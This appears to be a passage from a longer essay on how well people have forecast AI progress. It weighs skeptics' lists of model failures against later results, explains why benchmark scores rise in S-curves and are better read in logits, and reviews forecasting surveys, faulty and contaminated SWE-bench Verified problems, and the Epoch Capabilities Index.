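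GPT-3 came out a few months later and no longer made many of these errors, so Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote a new list. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), they report that the model wrote "You are now dead" to continue a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

In June 2022 Alexander tried many of the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers were graded. Alexander gave it four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried a similar question alongside the prompts GPT-2 had failed, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data. He concluded that specific failures like these tend to disappear within a year or two.

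Davis found a flaw in Alexander's method, which Marcus passed on in a reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails*. Alexander had retested only the questions that the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the newer model had started getting wrong. The models also choose their words partly at random, and Marcus had already noticed that GPT-2's answers varied wildly between attempts. If a model with a 50% chance of getting any question right failed six questions out of twelve and was retested on those six, it would get about three right. It would appear to have improved from nothing to 50% without having changed. Davis reran the full 2020 set and found a much smaller improvement than Alexander had, with some backsliding. Alexander's scores therefore exaggerate the progress, though they are probably right about its direction. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than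 GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly.

He denied that this mattered, arguing that the newer models had been trained on more text but still had no model of the world, and that people could still break them easily. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find such failures.

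The two men were defending different claims. The claim that people will still be able to find failures is true of almost any system, and of any person. The claim that systems like this will not do X is a capability forecast, and the errors on Marcus's lists were poor evidence for it because they kept disappearing. Alexander gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old. He gave only a 40% chance that the first generally recognized human-level AI would need no further major change in approach.

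The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before. In *Will future deep learning models …*, he argued that even if it did, this would not show that the models were approaching human-level AI or that human language works the same way. That is a reasonable position about the nature of intelligence. It also means that errors can't settle the question, whether or not they are later fixed, so they shouldn't count as evidence for his position when they appear.

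### The wall

Marcus made a broader case in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), which appeared that March. It combined three arguments about scaling, the practice of making models larger and training them on more data:

- Scaling had improved the prediction of words, which is not the same as comprehension.
- The "scaling laws" that described this improvement were observed regularities, and might stop holding as Moore's law arguably had.
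- Larger models were already faltering on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

Marcus thought progress would probably require combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols, as in algebra. As evidence, he cited a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

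The second argument was sound but gave no reason to expect the laws to fail soon. The third could be tested, and its claim about reasoning held up poorly. Less than four months after the essay appeared, Minerva made its large gain on competition mathematics. The complaint about truthfulness held up much better.

How wrong the essay was depends on what it predicted. Its title was bolder than its text, in which Marcus wrote only that the field might already be reaching limits. He later told Communications of the ACM that it was an argument about why scaling wouldn't lead to human-level AI. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, someone who appears to be Marcus described the 2022 claim as being that scaling training data alone would not solve the problems of invented facts and reasoning. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would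 raise the same concerns again.

The narrow version has considerable support, because much of the later progress in reasoning came from new kinds of training and not from size alone. But a claim about pure scaling is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do, since laboratories can change more than the scale. Anyone who read the title in 2022 and expected AI systems to stop improving was badly wrong, even if Marcus was right about why scaling alone would not be enough.

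### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw all the objects in a complicated request but often combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most such errors. A reader called Vitor replied that truly solving the problem required an internal model of the world and seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

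They bet $100 on five prompts, such as a stained glass scene of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that is holding a key. Alexander would win if, on June 1, 2025, the best available system got at least three of them exactly right, with ten attempts at each. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

| Date | System | Prompts judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
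| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander) or 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander) or 4 (a LessWrong user) |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 |

Alexander claimed in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had already won. Google's Imagen would not generate people, so he had asked for robots instead and counted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Readers objected. Staff at Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI output, graded the pictures and accepted only the one of a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat. They rejected others because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

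Other people also expected a win too early. The Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that a system would win to the satisfaction of Surge's Edwin Chen during 2023, but none did. At the end of 2024, a LessWrong user counted four successes for Google's Imagen 3 in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, but by then Alexander had decided to wait for the deadline.

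Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. First-try success is much stronger evidence than the terms required, because a system that usually failed could have won under them. Given ten attempts at a scene, a system that succeeds only one time in ten has a 65% chance of drawing it correctly at least once. Alexander came to think that the judges had been right to reject the earlier claimed wins.

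Vitor's forecast was wrong, but he may have been right that drawing these scenes requires a world model, because the newer systems may have learned something like one. Or perhaps the scenes never required one. In either case, DALL-E 2's mistakes would not have shown a lasting limit. Alexander was wrong about timing, since "a few months" turned into three years. Even then, 4o still made mistakes when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specific headline and a raven holding a key.

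### An exam and a moved table

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest midterm in labor economics, and it got a D. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and saw no reason to treat AI as an exception. Matthew Barnett, who had bet against rapid AI progress in April 2022, took the other side nine months later in a $500 bet with Caplan. Under the terms set out in *AI Bet!*, Caplan would grade an AI system of Barnett's choice on his six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029, and Barnett would win if it got an A on at least five.

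Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4, and a reader ran it on the same exam. Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 73 out of 100, well above the 60 needed for an A and good enough for fourth place in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and even odds between an A and a B by 2029. He first suspected that his post about the exam had entered the training data, but friends assured him that it hadn't. His *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* describes a better check, a new exam on which GPT-4 scored 74, where an A started at 50.

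Caplan did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He sensibly distinguished losing a bet from having made a bad forecast. Barnett graded GPT-4's answers to the original exam in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, and wasn't sure that GPT-4 could yet get five As out of six. It still made some elementary mistakes. Caplan gave it 3 out of 10 on a question about licensing mechanics because it misapplied supply and demand. One reader blamed the format, which required the model to write "true" or "false" before working through the reasons.

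Caplan's use of the D was the weakest kind of argument from failure, because he gave no reason the grade would stay low. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, did give a reason for a lasting limit when he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He believed that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it, however large the model became, because no text explains something so obvious.

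By 2023 language models were answering LeCun's question correctly. Some may have seen discussions of his example, but they could also answer new versions with different objects and furniture. He may have been nearly right that no text says objects move with the table they rest on. But people often write about spilled drinks, overturned carts and trays carried across rooms, and a model can learn the rule from such stories. LeCun had shown at most that the text didn't state the rule explicitly, which doesn't mean it lacked the information needed to infer it.

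This was still a better argument than a list of errors, because LeCun specified the obstacle and the systems it applied to. A correct answer from a text-trained model was therefore direct evidence against it. He has kept the broader position and started a company to build systems that predict how the world changes. In *EP20* (2025), a December interview, he said that the effort to reach superintelligence by training and adjusting language models was "never going to work". That claim has no deadline and no agreed test, so a model's correct answer about the moved table doesn't refute it.

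### An out-of-date picture of the present

Skeptics sometimes cite errors that newer models no longer make. In early 2025 Marcus listed errors made by the free version of ChatGPT, which used a model from the previous May. For example, it left states out of a table that was supposed to include all fifty. Someone with a $20 subscription put the same questions to o1, a newer model that worked through problems before answering, and saw none of the mistakes.

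A forecast that starts from an outdated estimate of AI capabilities will be wrong even if it uses the right growth rate. With time horizons doubling every seven months, a year-old estimate is too low by a factor of 3.3, and so is every forecast based on it.

The technology writer Ed Zitron repeatedly said that AI had stopped improving, a claim the programmer Dan Luu reviewed in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). In December 2024, Zitron said that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year". In January 2026, he said that the models were basically the same as a year earlier. Together, these statements imply almost no change from the end of 2023 to the start of 2026. During that period, models went from writing short pieces of code to completing software tasks that take a skilled person hours.

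Zitron did explain why he expected a limit. He claimed that models already invented facts as rarely as they ever would, which would cap performance at its 2024 level. But a system that makes errors can still work well if something catches them. Luu had pointed out in 2024 that AI could code fairly well if it was run in a loop until the program compiled and passed its tests. Zitron's other reasons included a shortage of training data, but as Luu notes, developers can generate data as well as collect it from the internet. Zitron also wrote in 2024, in a passage that simianwords quotes on Hacker News, that he saw no sign that the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, could do significantly more than it already did.

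Luu finds Zitron wrong on nearly every prediction that had resolved, and wrong about the reasons as well. The review is openly scornful and mixes claims about AI's abilities with claims about company finances, so its overall verdict doesn't measure how well Zitron forecasts capabilities. Luu kept personal preference at least partly out of the selection by asking ChatGPT for a list of predictions without asking for bad ones. Luu then read the posts behind them and dropped claims that nothing could falsify, along with some that were nearly certain to come true, such as that OpenAI would either collapse or raise more money. Zitron's statements about amber and about a year without change were already false when made, so they don't need this kind of scoring.

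Experts with no public position to defend can also predict that a capability is years away when it has almost arrived. In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test on solving laboratory problems. Both groups typically answered 2030 or later. Tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio then indicated that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, before the study came out.

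### Failures that lasted

Some complaints from the same period have held up. Marcus said in 2022 that larger models would still be unreliable, and they do still sometimes invent facts. In early 2025 he said that agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, did not yet work well, and even the person who had retested his other examples agreed. Agents have since improved greatly, but they still fail at long tasks often enough that people need to check the results.

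Luu encountered the reliability problem after asking ChatGPT and Claude to check the review of Zitron for mistakes. They found real ones, whereas a year earlier Luu had found such checks nearly useless. But ChatGPT also reported errors that weren't there, including jokes it had taken literally.

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, measures failures of this kind. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right on repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Five independent attempts at 97% each would all succeed about 86% of the time, although real errors tend to cluster on the same questions. Kelly and colleagues argue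 that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do but not how badly it can fail.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with those than with questions in text. Skeptics had noticed related problems in image generation. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists an October 2022 test of how badly DALL-E drew the parts of objects and bodies, another with Marcus in December 2024, and a rerun with unusual body parts in July 2025. Drawing a picture and reading one are different tasks, so these tests do not explain the exam results. But Davis retested the same weakness over several generations of models, which is much more useful than finding a new one each time.

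The exam draws on questions that some model had failed, so it probably makes the best models look worse than a random set of easy questions would. Even so, a 3% error rate matters when nobody checks the answers or when each step of a long task depends on the previous one.

The complaints that lasted were mostly about how often systems fail, while the others were mostly about whether systems could do something at all. One success is enough to refute a claim that a system cannot do something, but showing that it can be trusted takes a long run of successes on questions chosen by someone else. Another plausible reason the complaints lasted is that a system can write a fluent answer without checking that it is true. Invented facts should therefore persist longest where there is no easy way to check them. This fits Luu's observation about code, which a computer can test.

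### Marcus on the mathematics of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with Anthropic's Claude. Marcus responded to both with different arguments from those about trophies and grape juice.

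In October, Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that OpenAI hadn't said how the model had produced the proofs, how often it failed, or whether it had gone back and forth with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. Without that information, he argued, outsiders couldn't yet tell whether the system was a real step toward human-level AI or a clever method that works only where a computer can verify the answer. This complaint is fair, and his conclusion follows from it.

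Marcus went further in November. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but wrote that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Nothing similar exists for medicine or business. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

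Alpöge's guidance of Claude is good evidence that AI did not do all the work. It is weaker evidence that AI could not have done so, because a guided attempt does not show how far Claude would have got alone. To show that the guidance was essential, one would need to know what Claude did without it, or which of Alpöge's decisions it kept getting wrong. Even if human guidance was essential in November 2026, this is again a fact about one generation of models. The guidance that comparable proofs need could shrink, just as the errors on the earlier lists did.

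Marcus's point about verification is stronger because it gives a mechanism, and he says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields. It also fits his older argument for hybrid systems, since Lean works by explicit rules. The Deep Blue comparison is less convincing because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and drafts letters. It is still unclear how much of the progress in mathematics carries over to tasks without a reliable check, and the proof doesn't settle that question.

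### When a failure is evidence of a limit

Two tests separate most of the failures that lasted from those that didn't: whether the failure shrinks from one generation of models to the next, and whether someone stated in advance a mechanism that predicts it.

To answer the first question, a tester should do more than rerun a list of old errors. The tester should use the best model available at each date, ask new versions of each test question several times, and include questions that older models got right, to detect any regressions. Comparing three generations of models is better than comparing two, and it helps to count errors instead of successes. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%, progress seems to be slowing, but the error rate has halved each time.

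A useful explanation of a failure identifies the obstacle, the tasks it affects, and the kind of system that would overcome it. "It has no world model" predicts mistakes but not which ones, so fixing any particular mistake doesn't refute it. LeCun's argument about text included a definite prediction, so people could find out that it was wrong.

| | Nobody stated a mechanism | Someone stated a mechanism |
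|---|---|---|
| **The failure shrinks** | Expect it to go, as with most of Marcus's early examples | The mechanism is probably wrong or incomplete, as with LeCun's table |
| **The failure persists** | Find out whether anyone has seriously tried to fix it | The best evidence of a limit, for systems built in the same way |

Even the strongest case, in the bottom right corner, is evidence of a limit only while the method stays the same. A forecaster who relies on it should say how likely the method is to change before the target date.

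The perception errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are a good place to apply this now. Extra reasoning helps very little, which suggests that the errors begin earlier, in how models process an image, but doesn't yet establish a mechanism. If the next two generations of models do no better on new versions of the same pictures, and someone can explain why, skeptics will have a much stronger argument than a list of mistakes.

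## Misreading what benchmark scores say

A benchmark score is the number of questions a system gets right, so how fast it rises depends on the questions as well as the system. If a system improves at a steady pace, its score on a fixed test will usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Someone who treats the score as a direct measure of ability can mistake this effect of the test for a change in the pace of AI progress.

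### Steady progress, uneven scores

Most tests contain a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. A weak system can answer only the easiest, and a modest improvement lets it answer few more. The same improvement adds many more points once the system reaches the medium questions, because they make up most of the test. Gains shrink again near the top, where few questions remain, so the score plotted against time forms an S.

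The usual formula for this curve is the logistic function

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where *p* is the score as a fraction and *x* is the system's ability relative to the difficulty of the test. When *x* is zero, the score is 50%. The table follows an imaginary system that starts at 2% and gains one unit of *x* every year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
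| Score | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 53% | 75% | 89% | 96% |
| Points gained | – | 3 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 22 | 14 | 7 |

After the first year, the system has gained only three points and seems to have stalled. A forecaster who assumes it will keep gaining three points a year will predict a score of about 15% in year 4, but the actual score is 53%. A forecaster who starts in year 4 and assumes gains of 24 points a year will continue will predict a perfect score by year 6, but the actual score is 89%. In year 7, the score rises half as much as it did in year 6, which looks like stalling, even though the system has improved exactly as much as in every other year.

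Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes being misled by low scores. In August 2025 Todd joined the LEAP panel and forecast scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems with computer-checkable answers. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but the best system already had 53% at the end of 2025.

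Todd attributes these misses partly to guessing that the recent speed-up in AI progress might partially fade. Todd also cites not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, and much bigger than one from 10% to 12%. Todd worked this out after seeing the results, but the arithmetic is correct.

### Measuring progress in logits

Solving the logistic formula for *x* turns the S back into a straight line:

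x = ln(p / (1 − p))

Statisticians call this quantity the logit of *p*. The fraction inside it is the number of right answers for every wrong one, so each gain of one logit multiplies that ratio by the same factor. By this measure, going from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71 logits, from 10% to 20% is 0.81, and from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Todd's doubling rule works only for low scores, though, because going from 40% to 80% is also a doubling but a gain of 1.79 logits.

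Real scores on two benchmarks from 2025 show the difference. OSWorld tests whether AI can carry out simple tasks on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix 500 real problems reported by users of Python software.

| Benchmark | Late 2024 | End of 2025 | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 72.6% | 48.1 | 2.10 |
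| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 80.9% | 9.2 | 0.51 |

On OSWorld, the best system went from 0.32 right answers per wrong one to 2.65, an 8.2-fold increase. On SWE-bench Verified, the ratio rose 1.7-fold, from 2.53 to 4.24. The OSWorld gain is about five times the SWE-bench Verified gain in percentage points, and about four times in logits (the logarithms of these ratios). Most of the gap between the two gains therefore has some cause other than the choice of scale.

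The logit assumes that 0% means no ability and that 100% is attainable. On a multiple-choice test with four options, though, guessing earns 25%, and if a tenth of the questions have wrong answer keys, a system giving its best answers can't score much above 90%. The usual fix is to replace the ratio p / (1 − p) in the logit with (p − g) / (c − p), where *g* is the score from guessing and *c* is the real ceiling. But the ceiling is often unknown until someone checks the questions.

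The straight line also requires the problems to be spread smoothly by how hard AI finds them. About a quarter of FrontierMath's problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. Epoch AI's review of 2025 forecasts reports that its writer had thought 75% a reasonable forecast for the end of that year, because models would soon manage most of the graduate problems. The actual score was 40.7%. The levels were a poor guide to what AI could solve, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

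Scores are also hard to compare when the test changes. OSWorld's developers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live data from the web, so the gain of 2.10 logits comes from comparing scores on two somewhat different tests. Scores on small tests are also very noisy near 0% and 100%. On a test with 40 tasks, one extra success raises the score by 0.10 logits at a 50% success rate but by 0.72 at 95%.

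Extrapolating in logits is also unreliable when the trend rests on too few data points. After the jump on MATH in 2022, repeating the previous year's gain in logits would have given a forecast of 93% for the following June, almost as far above the actual score as the forecast from repeating the gain in percentage points.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes AI Digest's survey of predictions about the end of 2025, which ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. At least some of the questions were answered by 421 people, most of whom came through the organizers' social media, newsletter and personal networks. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters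 saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Because the respondents expected fast progress, the survey is a useful counterpart to the tournament, which had many superforecasters.

Five questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench contains seven open-ended machine-learning problems. On each, the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, so a system that beats the reference solution scores above 1. Cybench contains 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.

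| Benchmark | Starting score given | Median forecast | Result | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.55 too high |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.03 too low |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.57 too low |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.03 too low |

The error on SWE-bench Verified is little more than half the error on OSWorld when measured in points, but the two are about equal in logits, because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale.

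The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because of luck. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous best had been 2%. The overall forecast of 40% came close because it combined forecasts made before the announcement, whose median was about 30 points too low, with later ones, whose median was about 10 points too high.

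Those who answered later also had an inflated starting point. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, but Epoch AI, whose tests decided the final result, later measured o3 at no more than 18.7%. The rise from 18.7% to 40.7% is 1.09 logits, compared with 0.78 from 24%.

The RE-Bench result is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have scored higher. A few respondents predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on the seven tasks. They probably extended a trend without checking for a maximum score.

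Only a few dozen people explained their answers on Cybench. Some said that the tasks were hard, without working out what that implied for the score or looking at the trend. Others thought that AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores because strong hacking ability would bring unwelcome attention. That forecast about publicity turned out to be wrong. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of the 39 tasks it attempted.

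The survey contributed to the miss. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score was 35%, because they did not know that a US government institute had already measured a model at 45%. The median forecast of 62% was a gain of 1.11 logits over 35%. The same gain from 45% would give 71%, so the outdated figure could explain 9 of the 20 points by which the median fell short.

Most of the prominent forecasters predicted scores that were too high. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, submitted her predictions a week before the o3 announcement. She reports in Planned Obsolescence that they were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that three of its staff did especially well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median forecast, and that each did worst on a benchmark where they had expected too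 much progress. Someone who expected fast progress everywhere would get both results, so their success on Cybench is not much evidence of insight into hacking.

### Forecasts of risk, revenue and public concern

The other questions were about how AI would affect the world, or at least how its makers would rate its dangers. Four of them used the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for grading its models' risks as low, medium, high or critical.

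| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk rises from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion risk rises from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Autonomy risk rises from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
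| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

A model could reach the high level for weapons either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving useful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that truly new threats would be hard for AI, and they seem to have been right. But they also doubted that a model could help beginners much, and GPT-5.2 appears to have met the second condition.

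The revenue forecast also started from an outdated figure. The survey listed the companies' annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of this dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the correct figure would give about $22 billion, which would have removed roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest of the shortfall came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose by a factor of about 4.8 from the correct figure.

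Public concern rose much less than expected. Some people predicted more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety worries would alarm the public within the year.

Respondents could also give ranges they were 80% sure of. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Everyone faced the same outcome on each question, so these percentages mainly reflect how surprising each outcome was and are weak evidence about anyone's calibration.

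People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree completely about how much those scores matter. Respondents who expected human-level AI later than 2030, the typical respondent's date, predicted the benchmarks just as well as the others. The accurate forecasts therefore don't show that human-level AI is on course for 2030, although AI Futures Project notes that they would "naively" suggest it.

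### Why SWE-bench Verified stopped rising

Those who predicted about 90% on SWE-bench Verified had sensible reasons. The tasks suited the new reasoning models, and companies were working hard to improve their scores because they featured the benchmark in announcements. Some respondents also argued that o3's 71.7% put AI on the steep part of the S-curve, where scores climb quickly, but the curve is steepest at 50%. A small gain in ability adds about four-fifths as many points at 72% as it does at 50%, and about two-fifths as many at 88%.

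The 71.7% also overstated where AI stood. According to Binksmith and colleagues, it was o3's best result from five attempts at each problem, and the survey counted only single attempts, since a working programmer can't use the hidden tests to pick the best of five. The best single-attempt score that December was 62%. Going from 62% to 88% takes 1.50 logits, compared with 1.06 from 71.7%. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, also overshot from a starting point of 72%. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives the best actual score as 74.5%.

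In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created in 2024 by cleaning up an older one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and asks whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

To find out, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. A system passes a problem only if its code passes tests that it cannot see, and many of these tests rejected correct code:

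- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no system could pass them, the ceiling would be 83.6%, and using that ceiling in the formula changes the gain from 71.7% to 80.9% from 0.51 logits to 1.60. This probably overcorrects, because models do pass some of the faulty problems. The many models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, and a ceiling of 87% gives a gain of 1.04 logits. The apparent slowdown therefore depends heavily on how many problems are faulty, which nobody knew when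 people made their forecasts.

Some models passed the faulty problems because the answers were in their training data. The problems and their solutions are public, and AI companies train models on public code, so the test can become part of that data, which researchers call contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about that setting from the software's release notes.

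OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem, with 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

This proves that the models had memorized some of the test. It doesn't show how much that raised their scores, although OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a rise or plateau near the top of this benchmark is weak evidence about programming ability.

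Benchmark scores also depend on the software around the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", reports that the same models scored significantly higher in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded its testing setup.

### Joining many tests into one scale

Any single test eventually runs out, so following AI over several years means joining tests together. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, adapts a method from education that compares students who have taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

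expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores change as capability rises. The logit of the score is α(C − D). A computer estimates all three together from the benchmark scores alone, without data on release dates or computing power.

Scores from different tests can be put on one scale because some models have taken more than one of the tests. When two models take the same test, their scores indicate which is more capable, and when one model takes two tests, its scores indicate which test is harder. A chain of such comparisons can link an old model to a new one even if no single test suits both. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are scaled to those two values.

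Scores on some benchmarks rise suddenly because those benchmarks have steeper slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but a model needs about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The best index score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the gain would take about two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. A forecaster who watched only ARC-AGI would therefore infer much faster AI progress than one who watched only WeirdML.

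The trend of 14 points a year began with OpenAI's first reasoning models. Models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year over the same period. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the change came in April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, but warned that the oldest data are very uncertain. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, which matches the faster of METR's estimates.

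Progress in 2026 was faster still. The best score in January was 154, and the trend implied about 168 by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast 169. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 169 and Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, 174. A score of 174 is 6 points above the trend's year-end value, or about five months of progress at the old rate. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new results.

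AI Digest's second survey closed in January 2026 and resolves at the end of the year, but a prediction market that copied one of its questions gives an early indication. The question was about FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of even harder problems added in 2025. In February, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave AI about a 13% chance of reaching 80% by the end of December. By June, traders in a broader Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, gave it a 99% chance.

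The index has some of the same faults as its benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that the index will overestimate models if companies train them to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI's own tests reduce the harm from companies publishing only their best results, but they cannot undo contamination.

Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but whether 10 points mean the same improvement at 100 as at 140 depends on the logistic formula. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others, which could make a steady trend look like an accelerating one. This is a good reason to check for acceleration on other measures, as Epoch AI does with METR's time horizon and a separate mathematics index.

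A high index score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

A single number also doesn't show which abilities are improving. Cotra made forecasts about specific tasks as well as the index in January 2026, and reviewed them in Planned Obsolescence that August. AI was far ahead of expectations in mathematics, where several systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, and roughly on schedule in video. No AI was known to have organized a wedding for 100 guests, which requires months of dealing with vendors and revising the seating chart.

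## Choosing the wrong past cases for comparison

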